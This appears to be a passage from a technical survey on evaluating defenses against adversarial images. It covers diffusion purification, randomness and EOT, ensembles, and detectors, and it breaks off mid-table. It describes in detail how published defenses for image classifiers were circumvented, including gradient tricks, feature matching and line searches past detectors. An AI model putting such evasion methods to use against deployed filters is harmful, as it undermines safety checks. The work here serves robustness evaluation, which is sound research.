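1. Add noise. The defense computes $x' = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha$ is about 0.9 on CIFAR-10. This typically moves a colour value by about 40 of its 255 levels, or five times the attacker's limit of 8.
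2. Remove the noise. A diffusion model estimates the noise in the image and subtracts a little of it, repeating this about 100 times. In the standard version it also adds a small amount of fresh noise at each step.
3. Classify the result with an ordinary classifier.

The added noise is meant to drown out the attacker's change, and the diffusion model then restores a clean picture. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise never makes the distributions of clean and adversarial images less alike. Too much noise also erases what the picture shows, so the designers have to limit how much they add. Nie and colleagues reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, compared with 65.24% for the best model of the same size adversarially trained without extra data.

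Nie and colleagues also ran an ablation in which they replaced the random denoising with a deterministic version that adds no fresh noise. Accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly, from 89.02% to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell to 39.86%. They suggested that the deterministic version was easier to attack because it was less random. If so, much of the defense's robustness might come from unpredictability, and less from cleaning the image.

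### Evidence for the denoiser

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues argued that randomness contributes little. They made deterministic versions of three random defenses by resetting the seed before each prediction, then attacked both versions of each defense with PGD.

Lucas and colleagues tested randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The random and deterministic versions were about equally robust when the vote included five or more copies, and the published defense uses 100. They concluded that the voting makes this defense robust. The deterministic version loses smoothing's mathematical guarantee, which requires fresh random samples.

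They were surprised that knowing the noise didn't help the attacker here. A likely reason is that a vote over many copies comes out much the same whichever noise the defense drew.

Another defense uses an energy-based model, a classifier that also scores how plausible an image is. The defense adds noise once and then adjusts the image towards a better score. Lucas and colleagues ran it with one, two and five noisy copies per image and compared the two versions at four limits on how much an attack could change the image. The two versions were nearly identical in robustness throughout, and they credited the adjustment process.

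DiffPure was the third defense, and here the seed did matter:

| Noise patterns that DiffPure cycled through | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 1 (deterministic) | 67% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 88%, the same as with unrestricted noise |

Since 67% is about three-quarters of 88%, Lucas and colleagues attributed most of DiffPure's robustness to the denoising.

The 67% is hard to interpret because the supposedly deterministic defense may still have been random. Lucas and colleagues fixed the initial noise, which they described as DiffPure's only random component. But the standard version also draws noise at every denoising step, and those draws may still have varied.

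Fixing the seed also makes the defense deterministic, so an evaluator can search it by brute force. Lucas and colleagues took slices of one to six dimensions through the space around an image and tested a grid of points in each. They compared this grid search with PGD in the same slices, on an undefended network and on the network that keeps only its largest activations. The figures are shares of all the images on which at least one method succeeded.

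| Network | Grid search | PGD, one start | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Keeps only the largest activations | 95% | 63% | 91% |

On the defended network, PGD missed adversarial examples that the grid search found, which is a sign of gradient masking. The grid search can't show that a defense is robust, because it searches only six dimensions and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

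### Repeated tries favour the attacker

Lucas and colleagues also argued that randomness can make a deployed defense weaker. Suppose that a random defense classifies a particular image correctly with probability $p$ on each run. If an attacker submits the image $N$ times and needs only one error, the defense survives with probability

$$p^N$$

A randomized defense that answers correctly with probability $p = 0.9$ on each independent try survives ten tries 35% of the time and fifty tries 0.5% of the time. A deterministic defense gives the same answer every time, so repeating an input doesn't help the attacker. On the first try, the two versions are equally accurate on average.

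They tested this with randomized smoothing by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image. The attacker resubmitted the image without optimizing anything. As the number of tries grew, the random version became less accurate than the deterministic one, even with 100 copies in each vote.

The argument assumes that an attacker can easily make many queries and needs only one to succeed. It applies better to someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter than to someone who has one chance to fool a camera.

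The same average accuracy can result from very different behavior. A defense with 46% accuracy might always classify the same 46% of the attacked images correctly, or it might classify every image correctly 46% of the time. If an attacker gets ten tries at each image and needs only one to work, accuracy stays at 46% in the first case and falls to about 0.04% in the second. Running each saved adversarial example several times shows which case the defense is closer to.

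### Evidence for the randomness

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, revealed the noise to the attacker and reached the opposite conclusion. They built two versions of DiffPure. The DDPM version draws noise at the start and again at every denoising step. The DDIM version draws noise only at the start and then denoises deterministically.

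Both versions begin with the same noising step. If that step protects the classifier by masking the attacker's change, revealing the starting noise to the attacker should affect both versions about equally. If the protection comes from unpredictability, the DDIM version should lose most of its robustness, because it has no other randomness, and the DDPM version should stay robust.

The DDIM version lost almost all its robustness, while the DDPM version lost less than 2 points. These are the full results for DDPM on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$:

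| Noise that the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Starting noise | 45.41% |
| Denoising noise | 35.25% |
| Both (the deterministic white-box setting) | 16.80% |

The two sources of noise overlap, much like the invented detectors P and Q. Revealing only the starting noise lowers robustness by 1.86 points, revealing only the denoising noise lowers it by 12.02, and revealing both lowers it by 30.47. The interaction term is $47.27 - 45.41 - 35.25 + 16.80 = -16.59$ points. The Shapley values are about 10 points for the starting noise and 20 for the denoising noise.

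An evaluator who revealed only the starting noise would have concluded that randomness hardly matters. If Lucas and colleagues left the denoising noise on, that may partly explain why they found so much robustness in their deterministic DiffPure.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much EOT helps an attacker who doesn't know the noise. GDMP in the table is another diffusion purifier, which steers the cleaned image towards the input image.

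| Defense | Clean accuracy | PGD, one draw per step | PGD with EOT, ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.26% | 69.04% | 55.96% |
| GDMP | 91.80% | 53.13% | 40.97% |
| DDPM version | 85.94% | 60.25% | 47.27% |
| DDIM version | 88.38% | 54.59% | 42.19% |

Averaging lowered accuracy by 12 to 13 points in every case. More draws brought the attack direction closer to the one an attacker with full knowledge would choose, but each additional draw helped less. With 20 draws and ten times as many steps, the DDPM version's accuracy was 41.02%, still far above 16.80%.

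Part of the remaining gap may be impossible to close. Liu and colleagues gave the attacker 128 noise patterns and averaged the gradients over them. The resulting change raised the classifier's loss only moderately, while a change made for one known pattern raised it sharply. They concluded that no single direction works well against all the patterns, as in the example with patterns A and B. But this test used single-step attacks on 128 images, and an attack with more steps might find a better compromise between the patterns.

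They also tried strengthening each part of the defense. Adding another random step to DiffPure's denoising raised robust accuracy from 55.96% to 59.77%, though clean accuracy fell by 4 points. Some of that gain could come from obstructing the attack, because extra noise makes the attacker's average over ten draws less accurate. Training the diffusion model on adversarially altered images raised the DDPM version's robust accuracy from 47.27% to 51.46%. It also raised accuracy when the attacker knew all the noise, so the denoiser itself must have improved.

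### Splitting the robustness in two

Liu and Wei had proposed matching the noise in a 2023 version of their paper, and their revised version turns it into a formula:

$$\mathrm{Robust}[f] = \mathrm{Robust}[f_{\xi_{\text{test}}}] + \mathrm{Residual}[\xi_{\text{test}}, \xi_{\text{attack}}]$$

Here $\xi$ stands for all the random values in one run. The first term on the right is the accuracy when the attack and the test use the same values. The residual is the rest of the measured accuracy, so the equation is true by definition. It is useful because Liu and Wei found quantities that predict each term.

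They measured these accuracies for a DDPM purifier on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Accuracy | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, noise unknown | 71.9% | 48.2 points |
| PGD with EOT, noise unknown | 59.3% | 35.6 points |
| PGD, noise known | 23.7% | 0 by definition |

The residual depends on both the defense and the attack, since it shrinks when the attack improves. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, revealing the noise lowered accuracy under BPDA from 63.7% to 29.5%.

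Liu and Wei attribute the residual to gradient masking, but it can have two sources. Write $R$ for true robust accuracy and $G$ for the amount by which an attack overestimates it, as before. Then

$$\mathrm{Residual} = \big[R_{\text{unknown}} - R_{\text{known}}\big] + \big[G_{\text{unknown}} - G_{\text{known}}\big]$$

The bracketed term with $R$ measures real protection against an attacker who doesn't know the noise. In the example with patterns A and B, it accounts for the entire residual of 50 points. Only the bracketed term with $G$ reflects a failure of the attack, and the experiments don't separate the two terms.

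The angle between the change the attacker made and the best change for the noise in the test predicts the residual. Cosine similarity measures this angle, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated directions. Changes made with two different seeds had an average similarity of 0.08, and EOT raised it to 0.17. The residual fell steadily as similarity rose, but none of the attacks had a similarity between 0.2 and 1, so how the residual behaves over most of the scale is a guess.

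To explain the robustness that remains when the noise is known, Liu and Wei measured how far adversarial images were from their clean originals before and after purification. The average distance, calculated as the square root of the summed squared differences between colour values, grew from 1.08 to 3.64, contrary to the popular idea that purification moves an image back towards the original.

Most of the movement during purification comes from the noise and hardly depends on the attacker's change. In one test, many slightly altered copies of an image started at a distance of about 1.00 from their centre. Purifying them with fresh noise each time increased that distance to 3.28, while using the same noise each time reduced it to 0.24. With the noise fixed, the purifier moves the whole group to a new place and squeezes it, so the attacker's change is much smaller by the time the image reaches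 the classifier.

They call the amount of squeezing the compression rate:

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\lVert f_\xi(x+\eta) - f_\xi(x)\rVert}{\lVert\eta\rVert}$$

where $\eta$ is a small random change and $f_\xi$ is the purifier with its noise fixed. A rate of 0.2 means that the change comes out a fifth as large.

If compression explains the robustness, the compression rate should predict the accuracy. For each image, Liu and Wei measured how large a change to the purified image the classifier could withstand on its own. The predicted accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier can withstand the compressed change. The table gives results for purifiers with 100 denoising steps.

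| Purifier | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy, noise known | Measured accuracy, noise known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| DDPM without the noising step | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDIM | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions rank the three purifiers correctly, and two of them are within 3 points. The predictions for both DDPM versions are too high, perhaps because the rate comes from random changes, while an attacker looks for changes that the purifier compresses less.

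The middle row is also an ablation of the noising step. Against an attacker who knows the noise, the purifier is more robust without that step (34.9%) than with it (23.7%). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that noising drowns out the attack. Liu and Wei estimate that noising shrinks the attacker's change by only about a tenth and that denoising accounts for nearly all the remaining reduction, so noising mainly adds unpredictability.

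### Four estimates of one defense

Liu and Wei cite a sequence of estimates for diffusion purification on CIFAR-10: 70.64%, 46.84%, 45.83% and 16.8%. All four match their sources, but they don't measure the same thing.

| Estimate | Attack | Defense | Noise known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70.64% | AutoAttack with approximate gradients | DiffPure | No |
| 46.84% | PGD with EOT, gradients through a shortened purifier | DiffPure | No |
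| 45.83% | PGD with EOT, gradients through the full purifier | DiffPure | No |
| 16.80% | PGD, gradients through the full purifier | DDPM version with a smaller network | Yes |

The fall from 70.64% to about 46% corrects an overestimate. The last step, to 16.80%, changes both the threat model and the diffusion model, so it doesn't show that the earlier figures were 29 points too high. A fairer comparison for 16.80% is the 47.27% that Liu and colleagues measured on the same DDPM version without revealing the noise to the attacker.

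The way the gradient was computed affected the earlier figures most. Nie and colleagues saved memory by using the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process. This gradient is exact in theory, but the numerical solver introduces errors.

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) compared two ways of computing gradients for the same attack, PGD with EOT. DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% when the attack used the adjoint method and 46.84%, more than 27 points lower, when it backpropagated directly through a purifier with fewer denoising steps.

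Measured accuracy also depended on the attack. Lee and Kim found that AutoAttack left accuracy at 63.60%, almost 17 points higher than PGD with EOT did. Liu and colleagues traced part of AutoAttack's weakness to a bug in its version for random defenses, which accepted an adversarial image after a single misclassification that could have happened by chance. When they tested each candidate 20 times and kept the one that fooled the defense most often, accuracy for the DDPM version fell from 57.81% to 46.88%.

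*ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) obtained the 45.83% by recomputing intermediate results during backpropagation, which saves enough memory to use the full purifier. The attack used 200 steps with 20 noise draws at each step. Doubling the draws gave 45.64% and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, so more of either was unlikely to help. *DiffAttack* (2023) had already reduced the original 70.64% to 46.88%. Both attacks give a figure near 46% for an attacker who doesn't know the noise, though this is still an upper bound on robustness.

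Better gradients also changed the result of the original ablation. Nie and colleagues had found that making the denoising deterministic lowered robust accuracy by 31 points. When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with full gradients, robust accuracy was 45.83% with random denoising and 41.21% with deterministic denoising. The gap was now less than 5 points, so most of the apparent benefit of random denoising had come from a poor attack on the random version.

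### Whether a weak attack can divide the credit

The 88% that Lucas and colleagues measured for DiffPure is higher than the designers' 70.64% and close to DiffPure's accuracy on unaltered images, about 89% in the designers' tests. The attack on the random version therefore hardly worked, and later attacks reduced accuracy by about another 40 points.

Such an attack can't show how much each component contributes. Both 67% and 88% are upper bounds, and the deterministic version's 67% is well above the random version's accuracy under better attacks. The ratio between them also counts every image on which the attack failed as evidence of robustness. An attack that did nothing would leave both versions at 89%, and the ratio would attribute all the robustness to the denoiser.

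The denoiser accounts for a much smaller share of the robustness under stronger attacks. Liu and colleagues found that 16.80 of 47.27 points, or 36%, survived when the attacker knew the noise. The share is 41% if the comparison is their stronger attack, which left 41.02 points. For Liu and Wei, 23.7 of 59.3 points, or 40%, survived with EOT as the comparison. These shares are also uncertain, since a better attack could lower either number in each ratio.

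But Lucas and colleagues were right that the denoiser contributes something. The classifier that Liu and colleagues used had 0% robust accuracy without a purifier, so the 16.80% must come from purification unless a stronger attack removes it.

Their results for randomized smoothing are also consistent with the later findings on DiffPure. Smoothing averages away most of the randomness before producing a prediction, whereas DiffPure classifies one image purified with a single random draw. Knowing the noise therefore helps an attacker much more against DiffPure.

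### What the attacker may fairly know

Under the usual white-box threat model, which keeps the randomly drawn values secret, an evaluator should report about 46% for DiffPure. The deterministic white-box figure measures robustness with the randomness switched off, and should be reported as part of the ablation. It becomes a realistic estimate of robustness if an attacker can predict the random generator's output, for example because the defense uses a seed published with its code.

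An attacker who can try repeatedly falls between these cases. In the example with patterns A and B, an attacker who doesn't know the pattern succeeds half the time on one try, but 99.9% of the time within ten. A designer who relies on unpredictability therefore has to keep the values secret and limit the number of tries.

Changing which alterations the attacker may make can matter more than revealing the noise. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) describe DiffBreak, a 2025 re-evaluation whose attack makes smooth changes across the image and uses a perceptual measure to keep them hard to notice. They report that this attack can make standard diffusion purification collapse. The attack doesn't keep each colour value within 8/255 of its original, so its results can't replace the 46%. But they suggest that noise and denoising offer little protection against broad, smooth changes, which the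 denoiser may treat as part of the picture.

Wesego and Rooshenas also propose a new purifier, which adjusts the image in optimization steps that use the diffusion model at several noise levels. Each step already uses a gradient, so the attacker has to differentiate through gradients. They found that evaluations using attacks that don't do this can greatly overestimate robustness.

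## Detectors, ensembles and combined scores

Many defenses combine several outputs into one decision by adding scores, taking a majority vote, or rejecting an image if any detector flags it. An attacker needs to fool only two of three classifiers under a majority vote, but must get past all three detectors if any one of them can reject the image. An evaluator therefore needs to know which members or terms decide the outcome, and whether a single image can satisfy every condition at once.

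### Three combinations of weak defenses

He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested in *Adversarial Example Defenses* whether combining weak defenses produces a strong one. They attacked two combinations other researchers had designed and one they assembled themselves.

Feature squeezing simplifies the image in two ways. Rounding the colours to a few levels removes small changes to many pixels. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, removes large changes to a few pixels. The defense classifies the original, rounded and filtered images, and rejects the input if the class probabilities for any two of them differ too much.

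The attack looked for the smallest change that would succeed. The table gives the average size of that change, measured as in the purification experiments above, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. The attack succeeded on every image in all these cases.

| What the attacker had to fool | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier without a defense | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median filter alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
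| Colour rounding alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Complete feature squeezing | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, colour rounding accounts for most of the increase, and fooling the complete defense requires a change only 23% larger than fooling rounding alone. He et al. called even the largest of these changes very small. That is debatable, since a change of 4.76 equals turning about 23 of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white.

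In the CIFAR-10 column, the attack on rounding alone needed a change of 0.945, while the attack on the complete defense needed about 0.6. An image that gets past the complete defense must receive similar probabilities in all three versions, so it will usually fool the classifier after rounding too. Rounding alone should therefore be no harder to fool, and the attack on it evidently did not find the smallest changes. Like robust accuracy, these sizes are upper bounds, and a weak attack on one component can make it look stronger than the whole defense.

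Rounding leaves no useful gradient, so He and colleagues left it out when computing gradients and put it back when checking whether the attack had worked. Against the complete defense, they followed the gradients of the original and filtered versions of the image and kept only images that also passed the comparison with the rounded version.

The second defense that He and colleagues attacked combined a general classifier with specialists that each recognise only some of the classes. For each of the ten MNIST digits, one specialist covers the digits that digit is most often mistaken for under attack, and another covers the rest. The attacker chose a wrong digit and added up the losses of all the classifiers that could output it. All of these classifiers then output the wrong digit after an average change of 2.50, which is 81% more than the single classifier required. He and colleagues didn't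 attack the specialists separately, so their figures don't show which ones made the attack harder.

The third combination joined three detectors that were not designed to work together, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. The first detector is a network trained to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones. The second does the same using the classifier's inner layers. The third estimates how typical the values in the classifier's final hidden layer are. On CIFAR-10, fooling the classifier and all three detectors took an average change of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the classifier alone.

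The attack reduced the three detectors to one score:

$$D(x) = \max_j D_j(x)$$

Here $D_j$ is positive when detector $j$ rejects the image, so $D$ is negative only if all the detectors accept it. The gradient of $D$ comes from the detector with the largest $D_j$. Recording which detector that is at each step would show an evaluator which detectors the attack is failing to evade.

He and colleagues also made adversarial examples against each detector separately and tested them on the others. The figures are the percentages of examples that fooled the detector named at the top.

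| Detector used to make the examples | Image network | Inner-layer network | Typical-value detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 100 | 43 | 96 |
| Inner-layer network | 51 | 100 | 92 |
| Typical-value detector | 21 | 18 | 100 |

The typical-value detector adds little because at least 92% of the examples that fool either network also fool it, an overlap similar to that between the invented detectors P and Q. The two networks overlap less with each other, so an evaluator who wanted a simpler attack could start with those two and check the typical-value detector only at the end.

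### Comparing score terms across classes

When a defense adds up several terms for each class, the largest term doesn't necessarily decide the label. The classifier in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2018) illustrates this. It scores each possible label by how well that label would explain the image, whereas an ordinary classifier goes directly from the image to the label.

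For every class $k$, an encoder network takes the image and the class and produces a distribution over codes, which are short lists of numbers. The defense draws ten codes from it. One decoder network tries to rebuild the image from each code, and another tries to predict the label. Each code then gets a score:

$$\text{score}_k = -L_{\text{image}} - L_{\text{label}} + \log p_{\text{prior}} - \log p_{\text{encoder}}$$

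$L_{\text{image}}$ is the squared difference between the rebuilt image and the real one. $L_{\text{label}}$ is the cross-entropy between the predicted label and class $k$, so it is large when the decoder gives $k$ a low probability. The prior term measures how common such a code is in general, and the encoder term corrects for the code having come from the encoder. For each class, the defense averages the exponentials of the ten scores and takes the logarithm, then predicts the class with the highest result. A detector then rejects the image if its class probabilities differ too much from the average for training images of the predicted class.

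In this defense, mentioned earlier, only one of the four terms, the label term, differed much from class to class. Tramèr and colleagues found this by comparing each term's value for the correct class with its value for the other classes. The invented scores below, for a photograph of a cat and a single code per class, show why this matters. Each entry includes the term's sign in the formula.

| Term (invented values) | Cat | Dog | Truck | Highest minus lowest |
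|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | −120.3 | −120.6 | −120.4 | 0.3 |
| Label | −0.1 | −6.0 | −7.5 | 7.4 |
| Prior | −88.0 | −88.2 | −87.9 | 0.3 |
| Encoder | 70.1 | 70.3 | 70.0 | 0.3 |
| Total | −138.3 | −144.5 | −145.8 | 7.5 |

The image term is by far the largest number in each column, but it hardly affects the choice between classes. Write $s_{m,k}$ for the value of term $m$ for class $k$. The lead of the correct class $y$ over another class $j$ is

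$$\sum_m \big(s_{m,y} - s_{m,j}\big)$$

so anything a term gives equally to both classes cancels. Cat leads dog by 6.2 points here, of which the label term supplies 5.9. Without the image term, cat would still lead by 5.9. Without the label term, the three totals would be −138.2, −138.5 and −138.3, and a tiny change could alter the answer.

Attacking the whole score can waste effort because of the same cancellation. An attack that lowers the cat score may do so by making the image harder to rebuild, which lowers the dog and truck scores by the same amount and leaves the label unchanged.

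The real defense probably shows this pattern because, in the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, the image decoder receives only the code and not the class. If the encoder produces a code that describes the image well whichever class it starts from, the rebuilt image will be about equally good for every class. In other versions the decoder also receives the class, so the evaluator would have to repeat the comparison for those.

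A term that is about the same across classes on clean images may differ once the attacker changes the image, so the evaluator should repeat the comparison on attacked images. For a random defense like this one, it also helps to average each term over many codes, so that differences between classes don't come from chance.

Tramèr and colleagues first tried random changes to the images, and after a few thousand attempts accuracy on MNIST fell below 50%. The drop came from variation between the defense's random draws, which also made it misclassify some unaltered images. They therefore used 100 codes per class while making the adversarial examples, then tested those examples on the defense with its usual ten.

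Attacking the label term alone reduced the classifier's accuracy below 5% on both MNIST ($\varepsilon = 0.3$) and CIFAR-10 ($\varepsilon = 8/255$). Although the attack was not designed to fool the detector, the detector caught only 20% of the MNIST examples and 10% of the CIFAR-10 ones. With rejected images counted as correct, the full defense had at most 24% accuracy on MNIST and about 15% on CIFAR-10 against this attack.

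Fooling the detector by adding its own statistic to the attack didn't work, and it was slow because the statistic depends on the scores of all the classes. Matching the features of another image was much simpler. The CIFAR-10 version first passes the image through part of a pre-trained network, $\Phi$, and everything else in the defense works from the output. The attacker picks a clean image $x_t$ of another class and looks for a permitted image $x'$ that minimizes

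$$\lVert \Phi(x') - \Phi(x_t)\rVert^2$$

If the features match closely, the classifier gives $x'$ the label of $x_t$, and the detector receives probabilities like those of an ordinary image. This attack succeeded every time.

On MNIST, the best examples fooled the defense on 90% of runs. To find out whether the remaining 10% reflected robustness or chance, Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random draws. Fixing them didn't affect the model's clean accuracy. They then attacked the label term, stopping as soon as an image also passed the detector, and succeeded on every image.

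Feature matching works when the classifier and detector both depend on features that the attacker can control, so a detector that examines the raw pixels could still flag the image. Tramèr and colleagues also point out that matching another image's outputs is hard on an adversarially trained classifier, where small changes to the image have less effect.

### Which members a decision depends on

Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020), in *EMPIR*, combined three classifiers that store numbers at different levels of precision. One uses the usual 32 bits. In the CIFAR-10 version, the other two use 2 bits for the values passed between layers, and one has 4-bit weights while the other has 2-bit weights. The ensemble outputs the class with the most votes. Sen et al. expected the low-precision models to provide robustness and the full-precision model to preserve clean accuracy.

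Sen and colleagues reported that EMPIR raised average accuracy under four attacks on CIFAR-10 by 15.2 points. But an attacker would choose the most effective attack, and under PGD accuracy rose by less than 3 points, from 10.69% to 13.55%. The 10.69% is also suspicious because it comes from an undefended model at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about three times the usual limit of 8/255, where PGD should leave accuracy near zero.

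EMPIR's ablation compared low-precision and full-precision models on MNIST using an attack that takes only one gradient step. Three low-precision models kept 56.9% accuracy, compared with 31% for three full-precision ones. This comparison could look quite different under a stronger attack, since EMPIR itself kept 67.06% accuracy under the same single-step attack but only 17.51% under PGD, a multi-step attack.

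EMPIR was one of three ensembles that Tramèr and colleagues broke, along with the error-correcting-code defense and one whose training loss encourages its members to disagree. Sen and colleagues had averaged gradients only over the models that voted for the winning class, so the function under attack changed whenever a vote did. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the class probabilities of all three models,

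$$\hat f(x) = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(f_1(x) + f_2(x) + f_3(x)\big)$$

and ran 100 steps of PGD on the result. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at $\varepsilon = 0.031$, a much tighter limit than the designers had used.

The defense uses a majority vote, which can disagree with this average. Suppose two models give cat a probability of 0.6 and truck 0.4, while the third gives truck a probability of 1. The average is 0.6 for truck and 0.4 for cat, but cat wins the vote two to one. An attack on the average could therefore stop too early, or spend effort on a third model when fooling two would be enough. Tramèr and colleagues knew this, but tried attacking the average first to see whether they needed anything better. The simple attack was enough, probably because PGD kept raising the loss after the average prediction had changed and so fooled a second model as well.

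The 1.5% figure shows that voting gives little protection, but not how robust each member is. To measure that, the evaluator would have to attack each of the three models alone and then each pair. The pairs matter most because any two models that make the same mistake outvote the third.

In some defenses, the predicted class determines which member makes the final decision. Tramèr and colleagues attacked one in which an ordinary classifier picks a class, and an adversarially trained detector for that class then accepts or rejects the image. The designers' own attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the score of the wrong-class detector that already scored highest. That might not be the detector that checks the image. If the classifier now predicts "truck", raising the dog detector's score does not help the image get accepted.

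The improved attack fixed a target class in advance, made the classifier predict it, and then raised only that class's detector score. It did this for all nine wrong classes and kept the best result. Robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% with the detector's false-alarm rate at 5%. Doubling the steps to 200 and restarting ten times lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point, so some of the remaining robustness may be real. That would not be surprising, since each detector was trained on adversarial examples.

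### Two tests with conflicting demands

Targeting one component works when the others rarely reject the resulting images, but fails when fooling that component makes another more likely to reject them. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) designed a detector that relies on such a conflict in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*.

The detector applies two tests. The noise test adds random noise to the image and rejects it if the class probabilities change too much. The step test runs a gradient attack on the image and rejects it if changing the label takes too many steps. Ordinary images usually pass both, because random noise rarely changes their label but a deliberate attack quickly does. An adversarial image just across the boundary between two classes tends to fail the noise test. Pushing it further from the boundary helps it pass the noise test, but the step test may then reject it.

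The designers' attack used the four-term loss mentioned earlier, which has one term for the classifier, one for the noise test and two for versions of the step test. The table shows how often each test caught the images this attack produced on ImageNet, using PGD and a false-alarm rate of 20%. The learning rate controls how far each PGD update moves the image, and the step test in the table counts the steps needed to reach a chosen class.

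| Learning rate | Noise test alone | Step test alone | Complete detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

The first two columns of percentages show the conflict. As the learning rate rises, the attack passes the noise test more often and the step test less often. An attacker facing only the noise test could almost evade it, and one facing only the step test could get 79.5% of the images past it, but this attack never got much more than half of them past the complete detector. In each row the complete detector does worse than the better single test, because it needs looser thresholds to keep the same false-alarm rate, but no learning rate defeats it.

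The table shows only that this particular attack got better at passing one test as it got worse at passing the other. That is not enough to support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the two tests were mutually exclusive for an attacker. Adversarial images that pass both may still exist, since ordinary images can pass both.

Tramèr and colleagues found another reason to distrust the attack. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss but over 32% of the time with a loss based on the margin between classes. The choice of loss typically changes the success rate by a few percentage points. The code omitted the sign operation from PGD, so its steps became tiny wherever the classifier was confident. The step test had the same omission, so its count depended on the classifier's confidence as well as on the distance to the boundary.

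They dropped the four-term loss and dealt with the requirements one after another. They first ran 100 steps of ordinary PGD to make an adversarial image $x'$ that the classifier was very confident about, ignoring both tests. They then searched along the line between it and the original image $x$:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x$$

Points near $x'$ usually pass the noise test but fail the step test because they are too far from the boundary. Moving the image back towards $x$ brings it closer to the boundary, often through a stretch where it passes both tests and still has the wrong label.

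Trying 1,000 values of $\alpha$ took several minutes per image and sometimes missed this stretch, which could lie at $\alpha < 0.0001$. A binary search was faster and more precise. It moved towards the boundary if the midpoint passed the noise test but failed the step test, and away from the boundary if the midpoint failed the noise test but passed the step test. If the midpoint failed both, the search restarted with a new $x'$. About 14 halvings reach a scale of one ten-thousandth.

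This attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the images. The two tests had conflicting requirements, but an attacker could still satisfy both. Tramèr and colleagues thought the defense would probably have been more effective with the sign operation in its step test, but left open how robust that version would be.

A single score can hide the same conflict. The noise-based detector that served earlier as an example of adjusting thresholds compares the predicted class $y$ with another class $i$, before and after adding noise $\eta$. Writing $z(x)_k$ for the classifier's raw score for class $k$, Tramèr and colleagues split its statistic into two parts:

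$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[z(x+\eta)_i - z(x+\eta)_y\big]}_{\text{sensitivity to noise}} + \underbrace{z(x)_y - z(x)_i}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The detector flags an image when the sum is large. PGD makes the confidence part unusually large, while attacks that seek the smallest change produce images that are unusually sensitive to noise. Averaging over the noise during PGD (EOT) removes the sensitivity but not the excess confidence, which is why the designers' attack with EOT had limited success. Matching the raw scores of an ordinary image from another class brought the confidence back to normal. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged that matching loss over the noise, the detector flagged none of the adversarial images.

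### Telling a real conflict from a poor attack

A conflict between fooling one component and fooling another comes from the defense if no permitted image fools every component, and from the attack if such images exist but search steps that help against one component undo progress against another. In both cases, the evaluator sees the same trade-off when changing the weight on one loss term.

Li and colleagues saw such a trade-off when they attacked their generative classifier together with another of its detectors, which rejects images that have a low score for the predicted class. They used MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and increased the weight on the detector's loss. The last column below is calculated from the other two results.

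| Weight on the detector | Classifier accuracy | Successful attacks that the detector caught | Images that fooled both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

They took this as evidence that the attack couldn't break both components together. The last column supports only the narrower conclusion that no single weight worked on more than about a fifth of the images. Different images, and different stages of one search, may need different weights. The successful attacks by Tramèr and colleagues used a different detector and a larger limit on MNIST, so they don't directly refute these figures, but they do show that a failed weighted sum is weak evidence of robustness.

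In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain that an attack that minimizes a weighted sum of the classifier and detector losses may keep altering an image to fool the detector long after the detector accepts it. This uses up the permitted change while the classifier still gives the right label, a problem they call perturbation waste. Their selective attack avoids it by following the classifier's gradient until the classifier is wrong, then the detector's, and switching back if the label reverts.

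This can still go back and forth if the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions. Their orthogonal attack therefore removes the part of each step that would affect the other component, at least for small steps. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet images that the classifier assigned to a randomly chosen wrong class and the detector accepted, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

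| What the detector examines | Original evaluation | Selective attack | Orthogonal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
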